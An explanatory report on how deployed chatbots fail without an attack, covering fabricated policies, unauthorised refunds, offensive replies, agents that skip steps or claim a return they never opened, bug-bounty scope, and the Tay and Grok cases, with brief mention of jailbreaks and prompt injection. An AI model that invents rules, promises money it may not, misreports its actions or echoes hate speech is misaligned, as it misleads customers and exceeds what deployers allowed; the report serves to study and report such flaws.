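# Non-security failures of deployed chatbots: offensive output, wrong product and tax information, unauthorised commitments and functional errors

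## How a deployed chatbot works and the ways it can fail without an attack

A chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language. Shops, airlines, insurers and city governments put chatbots on their websites to handle questions about orders, refunds, permits and taxes, and many people take the same questions to general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Older chatbots choose from a set of prepared replies. Newer ones mostly run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue the text it receives. A language model can write a new answer to a question nobody foresaw, but that answer may be wrong. Non-security failures happen without an attacker. The chatbot insults a customer, misstates a rule, promises money its owner never agreed to pay, or fails to do its job.

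Most public chatbots involve two organisations. The developer trains the model, and the deployer offers the chatbot to users. A shop that rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic for its chatbot is a deployer. Other documents use different terms. The EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, uses "provider" for a body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name, and "deployer" for a body that uses a system under its own authority. A shop that commissions a chatbot and launches it under its own brand may fit both definitions. OpenAI, in a March 2026 account of its published rules for model behaviour, uses "developers" for the businesses that build on its models, which this report calls deployers. Anthropic calls them "operators". With a general assistant, one company usually fills both roles. Anthropic, for instance, writes the standing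 instructions for Claude's own website and phone apps, and publishes them in *System Prompts*.

### One question about a kettle

Suppose a customer asks a fictional shop's chatbot, "May I return an opened kettle after 40 days?" The shop lets customers who change their minds return an item within 30 days if the box is still sealed. Customers can also return a faulty appliance within a year, opened or not, for repair or replacement. The answer depends on whether the kettle is faulty, so the chatbot should explain that the ordinary return period is over and ask whether the kettle works.

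Four kinds of failure could reach the customer instead.

| Kind of failure | What the customer might read |
|---|---|
| Offensive output | A jibe about people who need 40 days to work out a kettle |
| Wrong information | "We take back opened kettles for 60 days." |
| Unauthorised commitment | "I'll refund you in full and add a £20 voucher." |
| Functional error | A third request for the same order number, a line of garbled characters, or no way to reach a person |

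### From the question to the reply

The user's message is the only part that neither company writes. People leave things out, and this customer has not said whether the kettle is broken. If the chatbot misreads the request, everything that follows answers the wrong question. *MonitrLLM* (2026) coded 194 conversations between people and language models and found a failure in 45 of them. The most common failure was misinterpreting or recasting the request, which happened in 15 of the 45, compared with 7 for factual errors. Many of the 15 came from programming and academic research, so the share may differ for a shop. Most failures in the sample became clear only when the replies were read alongside the user's own note on how things had turned out, because the replies looked plausible by themselves.

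In tests that *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes, the chatbot LeChat answered a question about a refund for a delayed bus using the rules for flights. It also wrongly stated that passengers could get a full refund if they asked before departure.

The system prompt contains the deployer's standing instructions, which the model receives before every conversation. According to Microsoft's *Is security really part of responsible AI?*, a deployer can use it to describe the assistant's personality, define what the model should and should not answer, and set the format of replies. Anthropic's *Customer support agent*, a guide for deployers, gives an example for a fictional insurer. The prompt gives the chatbot a name and a friendly manner, lists products and opening hours, and provides sample conversations and prohibitions, including one against promises or agreements the chatbot has no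 authority to make.

A chatbot can give bad answers because of the deployer's instructions, even when the model works properly. If a shop changes its return period and nobody updates the prompt, the chatbot will give customers the old one. A prompt that asks for cheeky banter makes an insulting reply more likely. The chatbot may also break a rule in the prompt, such as a ban on making promises. Developers train their models to follow such instructions (OpenAI describes a chain of command made up of its own instructions, those of the businesses that build on its models, and those of users), but training produces a strong tendency to comply that still allows exceptions.

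Few shops can fit every policy and product page into a prompt, so many add retrieval, which searches the deployer's documents and gives the model the relevant ones along with the customer's question. Usually, software converts each passage and the question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The deployer controls which documents are in the collection and whether they are up to date, while the search software may come from a supplier.

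For the kettle, retrieval has to find both rules. It may find the 30-day rule and miss the one about faults, or bring back the returns page for another country. Stanley and Lettie (2024), in *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots*, a report from the American research organisation MITRE, point out that the chance of finding all the most relevant documents falls as the collection grows. Retrieval problems can account for a large share of a chatbot's errors. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) sorted 1,497 errors that six models made on news questions. Failed retrieval accounted for 38.8%, and another 32.7% arose when the search found a source on the right topic whose details differed. The search engine is not necessarily at fault in all these cases, because the model often words the query and chooses among the results. The figures may also not carry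 over to a shop, whose returns pages are a far smaller and tidier collection than the news.

The model then receives the system prompt, the retrieved passages and the conversation so far as one long text, and generates a reply. The developer controls how the model was trained, and the deployer chooses which model to use and sometimes trains it further. Nothing in the generating step checks the reply against the shop's records. If the passage about faulty goods is missing, the model may generate a typical shop's returns policy instead. This is fabrication, which many writers call hallucination: a made-up statement presented as fact. It usually has the same confident tone as a correct answer. The model can also generate offensive language at this step, because the text it learned from contains plenty of it.

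A model may fail to combine two rules even when it has been given both. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 real exchanges from one company's chatbots, and human reviewers marked 174 of the replies as wrong. The error rate was 9.4% when a single policy governed the reply and 29.0% when several did. Questions governed by several policies made up less than half of the sample but produced 79% of the errors.

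Those questions might have been harder in other ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled test. They wrote questions in which several rules of an invented company applied at once, then split each question into versions that involved one rule apiece. Five models got between 2% and 4% of the single-rule versions wrong and between 16% and 49% of the combined ones. Length is an unlikely explanation, because the models did hardly worse on the longest combined questions than on the shortest. The researchers had picked tricky questions, so the percentages don't indicate everyday error rates, and the models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier. The gap between single-rule and combined questions matters most for the kettle example. For seven of the nine models in the full test, the hardest pattern was the one in which the chatbot must check a condition before it may go further. Whether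 the kettle works is such a condition. Typically, the chatbot gave what one rule allowed and ignored what the other required.

Many chatbots can also act through tools, which are functions in the deployer's own software, such as one that looks up or cancels an order. The model never touches the order system directly. In Anthropic's sample code, the model produces a request that names the tool and the details it needs, the deployer's program runs the tool and returns the result, and the model turns that result into a sentence for the customer. Whoever builds the application, which can be the shop or a software supplier, decides which tools exist and what they may do. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, makes this builder accountable for the tool connections.

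A chatbot with tools can state the policy correctly and still get the procedure wrong. It might open a return before checking the purchase date, or tell the customer that a return is open when it never sent the request. *PRISM* (2026) evaluated 35 business chatbots and agents and identified four classes of failure that accounted for most of the regressions its researchers saw in live use: the agent failed to use a required tool, broke an explicit rule, took steps in the wrong order, or skipped steps to reach the end. One agent asked customers why they wanted to cancel before checking whether they could. Tools also make unauthorised commitments more serious, because a chatbot that can issue refunds may carry out a promise before any staff have seen it.

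The output filter comes last. It is a separate program that checks the reply and can block it before the customer sees it. Control of the filter is more divided than control of any other part. Microsoft describes safety systems at two levels, one in the platform that hosts the model and another that the builder adds to the application. CoSAI makes the model's developer accountable for content filtering and the deploying organisation also responsible for it. It makes the builder accountable for the application's own safety systems. A shop that buys a finished chatbot as a service leaves most of this to its supplier.

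An ordinary filter has a fair chance of stopping a swear word, but it will probably let a wrong returns period of "60 days" through, because the sentence looks harmless and the filter doesn't have the shop's returns policy to check it against. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a collection of documented chatbot failures, gives this as a reason why general-purpose filters miss fabrications. It adds that such filters rarely match a company's own rules on matters like unwanted business commitments. An overcautious filter can also block good answers. If a customer writes that the kettle exploded and the reply repeats the word "exploded", the filter may block the reply and leave the customer without an answer.

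### Replies that fail in more than one way

The four kinds of failure overlap. A shop's chatbot might reply, "No problem, we accept opened kettles for 60 days, so I've refunded your £35." The 60-day rule is false, and the refund is a commitment the shop did not approve. If the chatbot never called the refund tool, the reply is also a functional error. Le Jeune and colleagues account for this overlap by allowing several labels per conversation. For example, they labelled a 2016 exchange in which Microsoft's chatbot Tay wrote that the Holocaust "was made up" as both misinformation and discrimination.

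Wrong information and unauthorised commitments are the hardest failures to tell apart, because a company's statement of its own policy is often a kind of promise. Stanley and Lettie classify a misleading answer about refunds from Air Canada's chatbot as false information, and have a separate category for deals the deployer did not intend. Le Jeune and colleagues include both misleading statements about policies and unauthorised commitments as examples in one category, "operational disruption". Counts from the two lists therefore cannot be compared category by category.

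Some of these failures are older than language models. A conventional chatbot, as Stanley and Lettie describe it, matches the user's question to a predetermined response and follows a fixed path through approved content. It cannot make up a returns policy, but it can match the kettle question to the script for unopened goods, give a rule the shop dropped a year ago, or offer a voucher from a promotion that has ended. It can also get stuck in a loop, or thank the customer and close the chat while the customer is still typing. It can cause offence even with no rude words in its script, for example by sending a cheerful stock reply to someone who has just reported a scald. Some deployers combine the two designs, sending high-stakes questions to prepared replies and leaving the rest to the model. A wrong match then does the same harm as in a conventional chatbot.

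### Provocation without a breach

Some users provoke failures deliberately. A bored customer may ask the chatbot to swear or talk it into an absurd deal, as when one persuaded a car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. These are still non-security failures as long as the user only talks to the chatbot and breaches no system or data. Companies formally distinguish flaws from security vulnerabilities in roughly the same way. The AI Act has a related idea, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use outside the intended purpose that may well result from ordinary human behaviour. CoSAI works through an example of a security failure, in which an attacker's crafted instructions get past a customer chatbot's safeguards and expose personal data from a connected database.

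Provocation explains only a minority of the known cases. Le Jeune and colleagues reviewed 68 documented failures and traced 76% to flaws in the model, 9% to technical flaws and 15% to intentional abuse, which includes some real attacks. The true share of provoked failures may well be lower, because the review covers only public cases and people who set out to make a chatbot misbehave tend to post the result.

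## How companies separate these failures from security flaws

Most large technology companies have a process in which outsiders report security vulnerabilities to a published address and the company fixes them, sometimes paying the finder. Failures such as a chatbot inventing a refund rule or insulting a customer usually fall outside this process, because companies define vulnerabilities narrowly.

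*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how people report AI failures, defines four terms that often get mixed up. The examples below come from the fictional kettle shop.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Conditions or behaviour that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects | The chatbot tends to make up a returns period when it can't find the right page |
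| Hazard | Conditions that may lead to an incident (a safety engineer's word) | Last year's returns page is still in the document collection |
| Vulnerability | Conditions that may lead to an incident (a security professional's word, used for threats to software) | The order tool shows any order to anyone who types its number |
| Incident | A real event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation | A customer relies on a made-up 60-day rule and loses £35 |

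"Flaw" is the broadest of these terms. A flaw need not have hurt anyone yet or involve bad intent. "Hazard" and "vulnerability" have nearly the same definition and differ mainly in who uses them, so the two terms don't help much in deciding whether a false refund rule is a security matter.

Security teams rely on a stricter definition from the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) programme, which numbers publicly known software vulnerabilities in a shared catalogue. The programme defines a vulnerability as a problem in a product that results from a weakness someone can exploit, and that damages the product's confidentiality, integrity or availability (quoted in Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*).

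### Three cases against the security test

Confidentiality means only people with permission can read the data. Integrity means nobody alters the data or the system without permission, and availability means the system works when people need it.

If a customer mistypes an order number and the chatbot replies with a stranger's name and address, the shop has a security vulnerability even though no attacker was involved. The reply breaches confidentiality, and someone else could exploit the same weakness by entering order numbers on purpose to collect addresses.

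Suppose the chatbot tells a customer that the shop takes back opened kettles for 60 days, although the returns page gives the correct rule. No private data has leaked, and the chatbot is still running. Integrity is also intact, because in security a loss of integrity means an unauthorised change, and nobody has changed any part of the system. The model generated a false sentence on its own. If an outsider had slipped a fake returns page into the document collection, the same sentence would be the result of an integrity failure, but the customer could not tell the difference from the reply.

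A chatbot's insult usually doesn't count as a security flaw, because the definition doesn't cover harm to a customer's dignity or a shop's reputation. It can count as one if an attacker causes it, for instance by hiding instructions in a product review that make the chatbot insult other shoppers who ask about the product.

OpenAI (2025) applies this test in its policy for assigning CVE numbers. The policy covers technical vulnerabilities that could reasonably compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability. It excludes model behaviour and content, including hallucinations and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its safeguards normally prevent. Confusingly, OpenAI also calls these excluded problems "AI model safety vulnerabilities". OpenAI generally assigns no CVE numbers to problems on its own servers, so it would probably not assign one even to a data leak from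 a chatbot it hosts.

### What AI vendors accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on company practice. It covers 264 AI vendors from nine product categories used by the market-research firm Gartner. The researchers searched company websites, bug bounty platforms and the wider web for each vendor's disclosure policy, meaning its published rules on how outsiders may report vulnerabilities. Bug bounty programmes pay outsiders for valid reports.

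The study found no reporting channel at 96 of the vendors (36%), not even an email address for security problems. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and the rest gave only a contact address. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI problems in their policies, though about half of the companies that develop models did. A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover it in practice. For example, the company behind the coding tool Cursor had no AI rules in its policy but had fixed AI vulnerabilities.

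Piao and colleagues also recorded whether each mention of an AI problem classed it as in scope, meaning the company accepts reports of it under the policy, or out of scope. Some of the counts are below.

| Problem | Mentions in scope | Mentions out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
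| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that a model will read. The numbers are small, but the pattern fits the security test. Vendors accept problems that expose data or bypass permissions, and mostly reject false statements. They are more evenly split on harmful output, but that row also includes insecure output, so some of its ten acceptances may have little to do with insults.

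The researchers then compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. The incidents involved 47 of the vendors and ran to the end of 2024. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26% of them and misinformation for 15%, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems as vulnerabilities. The mismatch is partly due to the database's heavy reliance on news coverage, since journalists are more likely to cover a false answer from a famous chatbot than a security hole that a company quietly closed. Vulnerability policies also aren't designed to catch every kind of harm. Piao and colleagues recommend separate reporting channels and monitoring for these failures, and don't argue for adding them to vendors' bounties.

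The study has less information on deployers because it left out companies that merely install a chatbot on their website, as most shops with one do. The sample included a few consumer companies, whose policies differed. Tripadvisor excluded attacks on its AI systems, and Skroutz excluded its chatbot by name. The travel site Priceline reviewed AI reports case by case and paid where someone could exploit the problem "in a meaningful way".

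### The rules at four large developers

Google has excluded wrong answers from its rewards under two successive programmes. The March 2025 version of its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* put misleading or factually incorrect content out of scope when users generate it in their own session, and listed hallucinations as an example. In October 2025, *How we’re securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a separate programme for AI. This programme pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in one of Google's main products, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. It pays nothing for content problems. Google said a vulnerability reward programme is not "the right format" for them, and it asks people to report them within its products, giving the model and the context.

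SecurityWeek also lists prompt injection among the exclusions, which seems too broad. Longpre and colleagues looked at Google's reporting form in January 2026 and found that three of its four categories of prompt attack were in scope. Content violations went to other channels.

In March 2026, OpenAI launched a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that can cause harm without being security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). It covers, for instance, harmful actions by an OpenAI agent (a program that acts for the user), provided the harm is plausible and material. OpenAI may also reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. An agent that cancelled the wrong order might qualify, but an invented refund rule in an ordinary ChatGPT answer probably would not, because it rarely has a specific fix. OpenAI explicitly excludes insults produced by a jailbreak, giving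 "rude language" as an example of a result it won't pay for.

Cattell and colleagues reported in 2024 that Microsoft's bounty excluded prompt injections unless they reached other users' privileged information. By August 2025, Microsoft had revised its AI rules more often than any other vendor studied by Piao and colleagues, mostly to adjust rewards, and had a separate severity scale for AI vulnerabilities. Anthropic's policy at that time invited reports on "model safety concerns" about Claude, which cover more than security flaws. However, Longpre and colleagues describe the company's paid model safety programme as open only to invited researchers, and they classify its public form as one for vulnerabilities.

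All these programmes cover the developers' own products. Someone who finds a fault in a shop's chatbot may not know which company's model it runs on, or whether the fault lies in the model or in the shop's documents. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on someone else's model either forward relevant reports or state which AI services they use, so that people know where to report faults.

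### When a user coaxes the chatbot into it

Provoked failures, such as the $1 car sale or the swearing that a customer got out of the parcel company DPD's chatbot, resemble attacks because someone deliberately made the program behave in a way its owner didn't want. But most companies don't treat them as security vulnerabilities.

Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, explain why Google left jailbreaks out of its rewards. Jailbreaks typically affect only the user's own session, which makes their impact hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a bug, but it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same. There may also be infinitely many jailbreaks, so preventing them all may be impossible.

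The first of these reasons best separates the two kinds of failure. Google's 2025 rules covered a hidden prompt injection that changes another person's account, but not a false or offensive reply that users coaxed out for themselves. This seems right for insults, because a customer who asks a chatbot to swear and succeeds has suffered no obvious harm, although the company may be embarrassed if a screenshot spreads.

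The boundary works less well for a chatbot that represents a business, because a promise made in one customer's session can cost the business money. Suppose a customer persuades the kettle shop's chatbot to promise £500. If the chatbot can only write text, the shop has an unauthorised commitment but no breach. If the chatbot has a refund tool with no limit and pays the money, the customer has caused an unauthorised change in the shop's accounts, and other people can do the same. It is then reasonable to call the missing limit a security vulnerability, even though the two conversations could be identical up to the tool call.

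Reports of provoked failures can be useful even when there is no security problem. An angry customer who swears at a chatbot may get the same abusive reply that a prankster got on purpose, and a company that dismisses the prank will not learn from it about this risk.

### The reasons for exclusion and the replies to them

Piao and colleagues collected the reasons that vendors give for leaving AI problems out of scope. Seven vendors said that the failure was expected behaviour. The travel company Skyscanner, for example, described some issues as "acceptable behavior from LLM models". Cattell and colleagues, who favour wider reporting, agree that some failures are expected. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some emails, so a report of one missed email is little use. They argue that reports of a pattern are more useful. The shop would learn little from one complaint if the kettle chatbot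 misstated the returns period once in a thousand conversations, but it could look for a fault if the chatbot did so whenever a customer mentioned an opened box. A few outputs are unacceptable even once, and Cattell and colleagues would judge failures between these extremes case by case.

Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact. The software company Asana, for instance, excluded bugs with "no measurable security impact". By definition, most false answers and insults have no security impact, but the customer may still have lost money. A company can set its threshold by harm instead, as OpenAI does in its Safety Bug Bounty. A harder problem is that one wrong answer often does little damage by itself. Some academics whom Longpre and colleagues consulted said that subtle misinformation can look minor to each person and still be severe across society. The team's reporting form now has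 separate severity ratings for individuals and for society.

Another five vendors excluded problems that nobody can reliably reproduce. This is a reasonable practical objection. Brown and Jaycox say that even a well-written report with a clear video is sometimes not enough, because closely related models respond differently and a fault can vanish and return as a model's training changes. They describe staff wondering whether a report is mistaken or the fault appears only about once in a hundred attempts. At that rate, if each attempt is independent, a tester has a 37% chance of missing the fault in 100 attempts and needs about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

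Supporters of wider reporting answer that the standard of proof can be statistical. OpenAI already accepts reports of hijacked agents if the attack works at least half the time. Reporting forms add to the difficulty. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and where the user was, but most forms either have a field only for the model's name or collect the details in a free-text box. A session identifier would let a company find the exact conversation in its logs and confirm the wrong answer without having to reproduce it.

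Only two vendors in the study excluded problems because they could not patch them. OpenAI says in its security bounty rules that model safety issues are not separate bugs it can fix directly and that they often take substantial research. That is a good reason not to pay for each one like an ordinary software bug, but a weaker reason to ignore reports. OpenAI does ask for reports through another form so that its researchers can use them to improve the model. A deployer often has simpler remedies, such as deleting an old returns page or correcting a prompt. Even when there is no remedy, users who know about a flaw can stop relying on the chatbot for that kind of question.

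Google states in its rules that "abuse risks are often inherent to product features" to explain why features that people can abuse need protections, and its programme pays for reports of such risks. Piao and colleagues, who take their title from this phrase, instead cite it as the kind of reasoning that keeps content problems out of scope. Google excludes false content separately, because there is another channel for reporting it.

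Overall, the vendors' reasons justify refusing a bounty better than refusing a report. Many companies accept these reports through another channel, but that channel may offer less. Longpre and colleagues compared two of OpenAI's forms and found that the security form came with a process for sharing reports with other affected organisations and a route to public disclosure, while the form for harmful content had neither.

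### A formal route for flaws

Cattell and colleagues propose a procedure called coordinated flaw disclosure for flaws that are not security vulnerabilities. As with security vulnerabilities, the finder tells the company privately and gives it time to act before publishing. The researchers define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the system's defined intent and scope, so the company must first publish a model card, a document that sets out the system's purpose and known limits.

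The kettle shop might write in its card that the chatbot answers returns questions according to the published policy. A customer who finds it inventing rules would send in the questions, the wrong replies and an explanation of how those replies contradict the card. The shop would check whether the samples support the complaint, then decide whether the failure is within scope. It could reject the report on statistical grounds, for instance if the customer had asked 500 questions and sent only the five that the chatbot answered wrongly.

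The customer could appeal to an independent panel. If the shop's defence depended on confidential records, the panel could examine them without disclosing them. If the shop accepted the report, it would keep the samples and rerun them periodically, since a new version of the model can bring back an old fault.

The main weakness of the proposal is that the company writes the card. Cattell and colleagues would let it exclude known problems that it does not intend to fix, or cannot fix, within a year. A shop could state that its chatbot "may give incorrect policy information" and reject most reports of fabrication. Such a disclaimer would matter less under the broader definition that Longpre and colleagues use, because a flaw can also break an implicit policy. Cattell and colleagues offer a partial safeguard. Once a general model has enough users for some purpose, such as tax questions, failures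 in that use would come into scope even if the company had never planned for it, but they do not specify how many users are enough.

A 2024 trial of the procedure at the hacker conference DEF CON used model cards, written reports and a panel for disputes. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) reports that hundreds of people took part. The trial showed that people can carry out the procedure at an organised event, but persuading companies to accept an outside panel's decisions in ordinary business is harder.

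### One form for many recipients

FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues presented in June 2026, addresses the more basic problem that people don't know where to send a report. The team examined 12 reporting systems run or proposed by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only 3 systems allowed anonymous reports. Some accepted only vulnerabilities, while others took any incident. The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, mostly in North America and Europe.

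The resulting web form accepts reports of any flaw, hazard, vulnerability or incident and sorts them with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the normal process stops and the form directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The answers to the first two questions sort reports into four types.

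| Harm so far? | Possible malicious use? | Type of report | Example at the kettle shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Real-world incident | A customer loses £35 over an invented returns rule |
| No | No | Hazard | A customer notices the false rule before relying on it |
| No | Yes | Vulnerability | A user finds that the chatbot gives a voucher to anyone who insists |
| Yes | Yes | Security incident | People have already used the trick to take vouchers |

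The voucher example shows that FLARE-AI, unlike the security test, treats a report as a vulnerability report if malicious use is possible, even if no data leaks and nobody alters the system. An unauthorised commitment could therefore count as a vulnerability in FLARE-AI and fall outside a company's security programme.

The form requires six fields: a reporter identifier, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. Contact details are optional. Reporters can fill in up to 30 fields, including steps to reproduce the failure. A customer who doesn't know which model a shop uses can choose "unknown". The form produces a file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients such as developers, security bodies and incident databases.

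FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when Zhu and colleagues released it on July 1, 2026. Anyone could create and download a report, but the system delivered reports only to the few organisations that had agreed to take them. One is the CERT Coordination Center, which has long handled software vulnerabilities. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, experts there review the report, contact the affected companies if warranted, and can issue a CVE number. This process suits a leaked customer record, but an invented refund rule would probably not get a number because the CVE definition still requires damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability.

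The refund rule would fit better in an incident database, but the AI Incident Database mainly collects cases that have been in the news, and few £35 disputes are. For most customers, it is still more practical to complain to the shop. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

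## Offensive language and images

An offensive reply is often the easiest chatbot failure to notice. Most customers recognise an insult at once, whereas a wrong returns period looks like any other answer. A screenshot of the insult can also reach a large audience within hours. The cause is harder to find, because an insult may come from the model's training text, earlier users, a line in the system prompt, or a customer who asked for it. A repair that works for one cause may not work for another. Image generators can also cause offence when they have too few limits or apply them in the wrong places.

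### What counts as offensive

Whether a reply is offensive depends on its context, so a list of banned words can't settle the question. A novelist may ask a general assistant to write a quarrel in which one character calls another a bastard, and the word is appropriate there. If a bank's chatbot uses the same word to a customer who has missed a payment, it insults a real person in the bank's name. A developer that supplies one model to both the novelist and the bank can't set a single limit that suits them, so part of the decision falls to the deployer, which knows its audience.

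In *SAFETYKIT*, a study of how to test chatbots for harmful replies, Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2022) call offence subjective and cite earlier work that recommends following the norms of the community concerned. In one of their examples, which contains no rude words, a chatbot called Alana read out part of a news article and told its user that Santa Claus was "definitely dead". This would amuse most adults but might upset a small child.

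Some classifications cover failures like this. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) lists "failure to comply with contextual norms" as a separate type of failure, alongside fabrication and faulty safeguards. Le Jeune and colleagues separate violence and toxicity from conduct that damages a brand, which includes sarcasm and an unprofessional tone. The kettle shop's jibe about people who need 40 days to work out a kettle would belong in the brand damage category, although the same line could be acceptable in a comedy app.

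### Patterns in the training text

Dinan and colleagues note that conversational models can repeat and even amplify the derogatory associations in their training text. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that toxic output is no surprise because developers first train these models on unfiltered online data.

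One reply from Zo, a Microsoft chatbot from the late 2010s, fits this explanation. When a user wrote that women exaggerate their problems at work, Zo answered "Heck women" with a sad face. The words are mild, but the reply is offensive because it agrees with the user, a pattern Dinan and colleagues call the yea-sayer effect. Even people find such agreement hard to label consistently. The researchers describe an earlier project in which annotators judged whether a reply agreed with the message before it. The annotators' judgements matched little better than chance (0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A single exchange also cannot prove that the training text caused the reply, because an outside tester sees only the chatbot's output.

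Dinan and colleagues tested the effect of a user's tone more systematically. They sent each of five programs four sets of 180 messages. The first set was largely innocuous, written by paid writers who were told to avoid offensive language. The second came from Twitter, the third from messages that people had labelled unsafe, and the fourth from conversations in which people had tried to goad a chatbot. They checked the replies against a list of offensive words and with software that scores text for toxicity.

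The replies often became more offensive as the messages did, though not for every program or every checking tool. Some programs scored better against goading than against plain abuse. The researchers suggest that goading tends to be subtler, so either the program missed the cue or the tools missed the offence in the reply. Kuki, a chatbot that works largely from hand-written rules, also gave some replies that the tools flagged. All five programs are far weaker than current models, so the test does not show how often chatbots offend today, but the user's tone also influenced replies in later cases.

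Developers can remove offensive material before training. NPR reports that OpenAI has employed large numbers of often low-paid workers in the global south to do this. According to research that Dinan and colleagues review, filtering may reduce the offensive text a model produces unprompted, but users can still get the model to produce it. Some chatbots trained only on clean conversations still responded aggressively to abuse. Further training on a small, carefully chosen set of examples also effectively limited toxic replies.

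### Tay and learning from users

Some chatbots change after release because the developer retrains them on stored conversations or lets them draw on users' recent messages. Users then supply part of the training text, and a small group that writes a lot can have a large influence.

Microsoft's Tay is the usual example of a chatbot producing offensive output. The company released it on Twitter in 2016, and within 24 hours users had baited it into racist and antisemitic posts, including praise of Hitler. Microsoft took Tay down and apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). It attributed the posts to a coordinated attack by some users, who exploited a weakness it had overlooked.

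It is less clear how much Tay had learned from those users. Hall told NPR that Tay and other chatbots with live access to the internet seemed to be taking in information in real time, which adds risk. Dinan and colleagues cite Tay and a later chatbot, Luda, as systems that users can provoke into offensive replies by sending hostile messages. A chatbot can reply this way without having learned from users, because the hostile message is already in the conversation. In the exchange about the Holocaust that Le Jeune and colleagues collected, the user had asked a neutral question, so the denial must have come from somewhere else, such as the training text or other people's messages.

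The right fix depends on whether Tay learned the abuse or users drew it out one message at a time. If Tay learned it, Microsoft could have stopped it from learning from the public or checked what it learned. Switching off the learning would not have helped if users drew the abuse out, because Tay would still have needed better handling of hostile messages.

The model behind a typical shop chatbot stays the same between updates, so one customer's abuse does not change the replies that other customers get. Abusive messages can affect those replies if the shop later trains the model on its chat logs without removing the abuse, or if the chatbot reads public posts before answering.

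### Grok's instructions in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, reads what the public posts on the social network X, which xAI owns. Users can tag Grok in a public thread, and it replies there.

On July 8, 2025, Grok posted antisemitic stereotypes, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", the name of a video-game character. It also linked a woman in a screenshot to an X account and accused the account's owner of celebrating the deaths of children in recent floods in Texas. NPR found what appeared to be the video in the screenshot on TikTok, dated 2021, four years before the floods. The X account seemed unrelated to the woman.

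xAI apologised and published an unusually specific explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update brought a set of outdated instructions back into use. They stayed live for 16 hours. To find the lines responsible, xAI ran ablations, which means taking out parts of the instructions and seeing whether the behaviour changes. It identified three lines:

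- One described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct.
- One told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and to reflect them in the reply.
- One told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging.

Only the first line looks risky by itself. Many shops might reasonably ask a chatbot to match a customer's tone, since a cheerful customer and a worried one need different replies. But matching the tone of an extremist post meant writing an extremist reply. According to xAI, the instructions led Grok to put engagement ahead of its "core values" and to reinforce hate speech from earlier in the same thread. Grok's own replies also became part of the thread, so one bad reply could make another more likely.

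NPR pointed instead to xAI's instruction, added the weekend before, that Grok should not avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed this line on July 8 but did not include it among the three lines it later blamed. Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Neo-Nazi accounts had goaded it, but Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references appeared without prompting, so manipulation by users can't explain all of them.

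xAI's explanation has the best evidence behind it, because the company could rerun the system with and without each line. Nobody outside could repeat those experiments on the version that failed. Ablations also leave part of the question open. They can show that a line set off the behaviour, but the model must already have been able to produce the hateful text. In Hall's view, the changes encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic content it had learned. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, likewise names Grok's training, which drew partly on posts from X, along with its instructions and the material it collects.

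xAI paused Grok's replies, removed the outdated code, reorganised the system around it and published the new prompt. The Grok account also announced a step to block hate speech before posts appear on X, which sounds like an output filter. Publication lets outsiders read the instructions, but it does not replace testing. xAI had already published Grok's prompt in May 2025, after what it called an "unauthorized modification" led the chatbot to bring up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa again and again. Two months later, another change to the instructions caused a worse failure.

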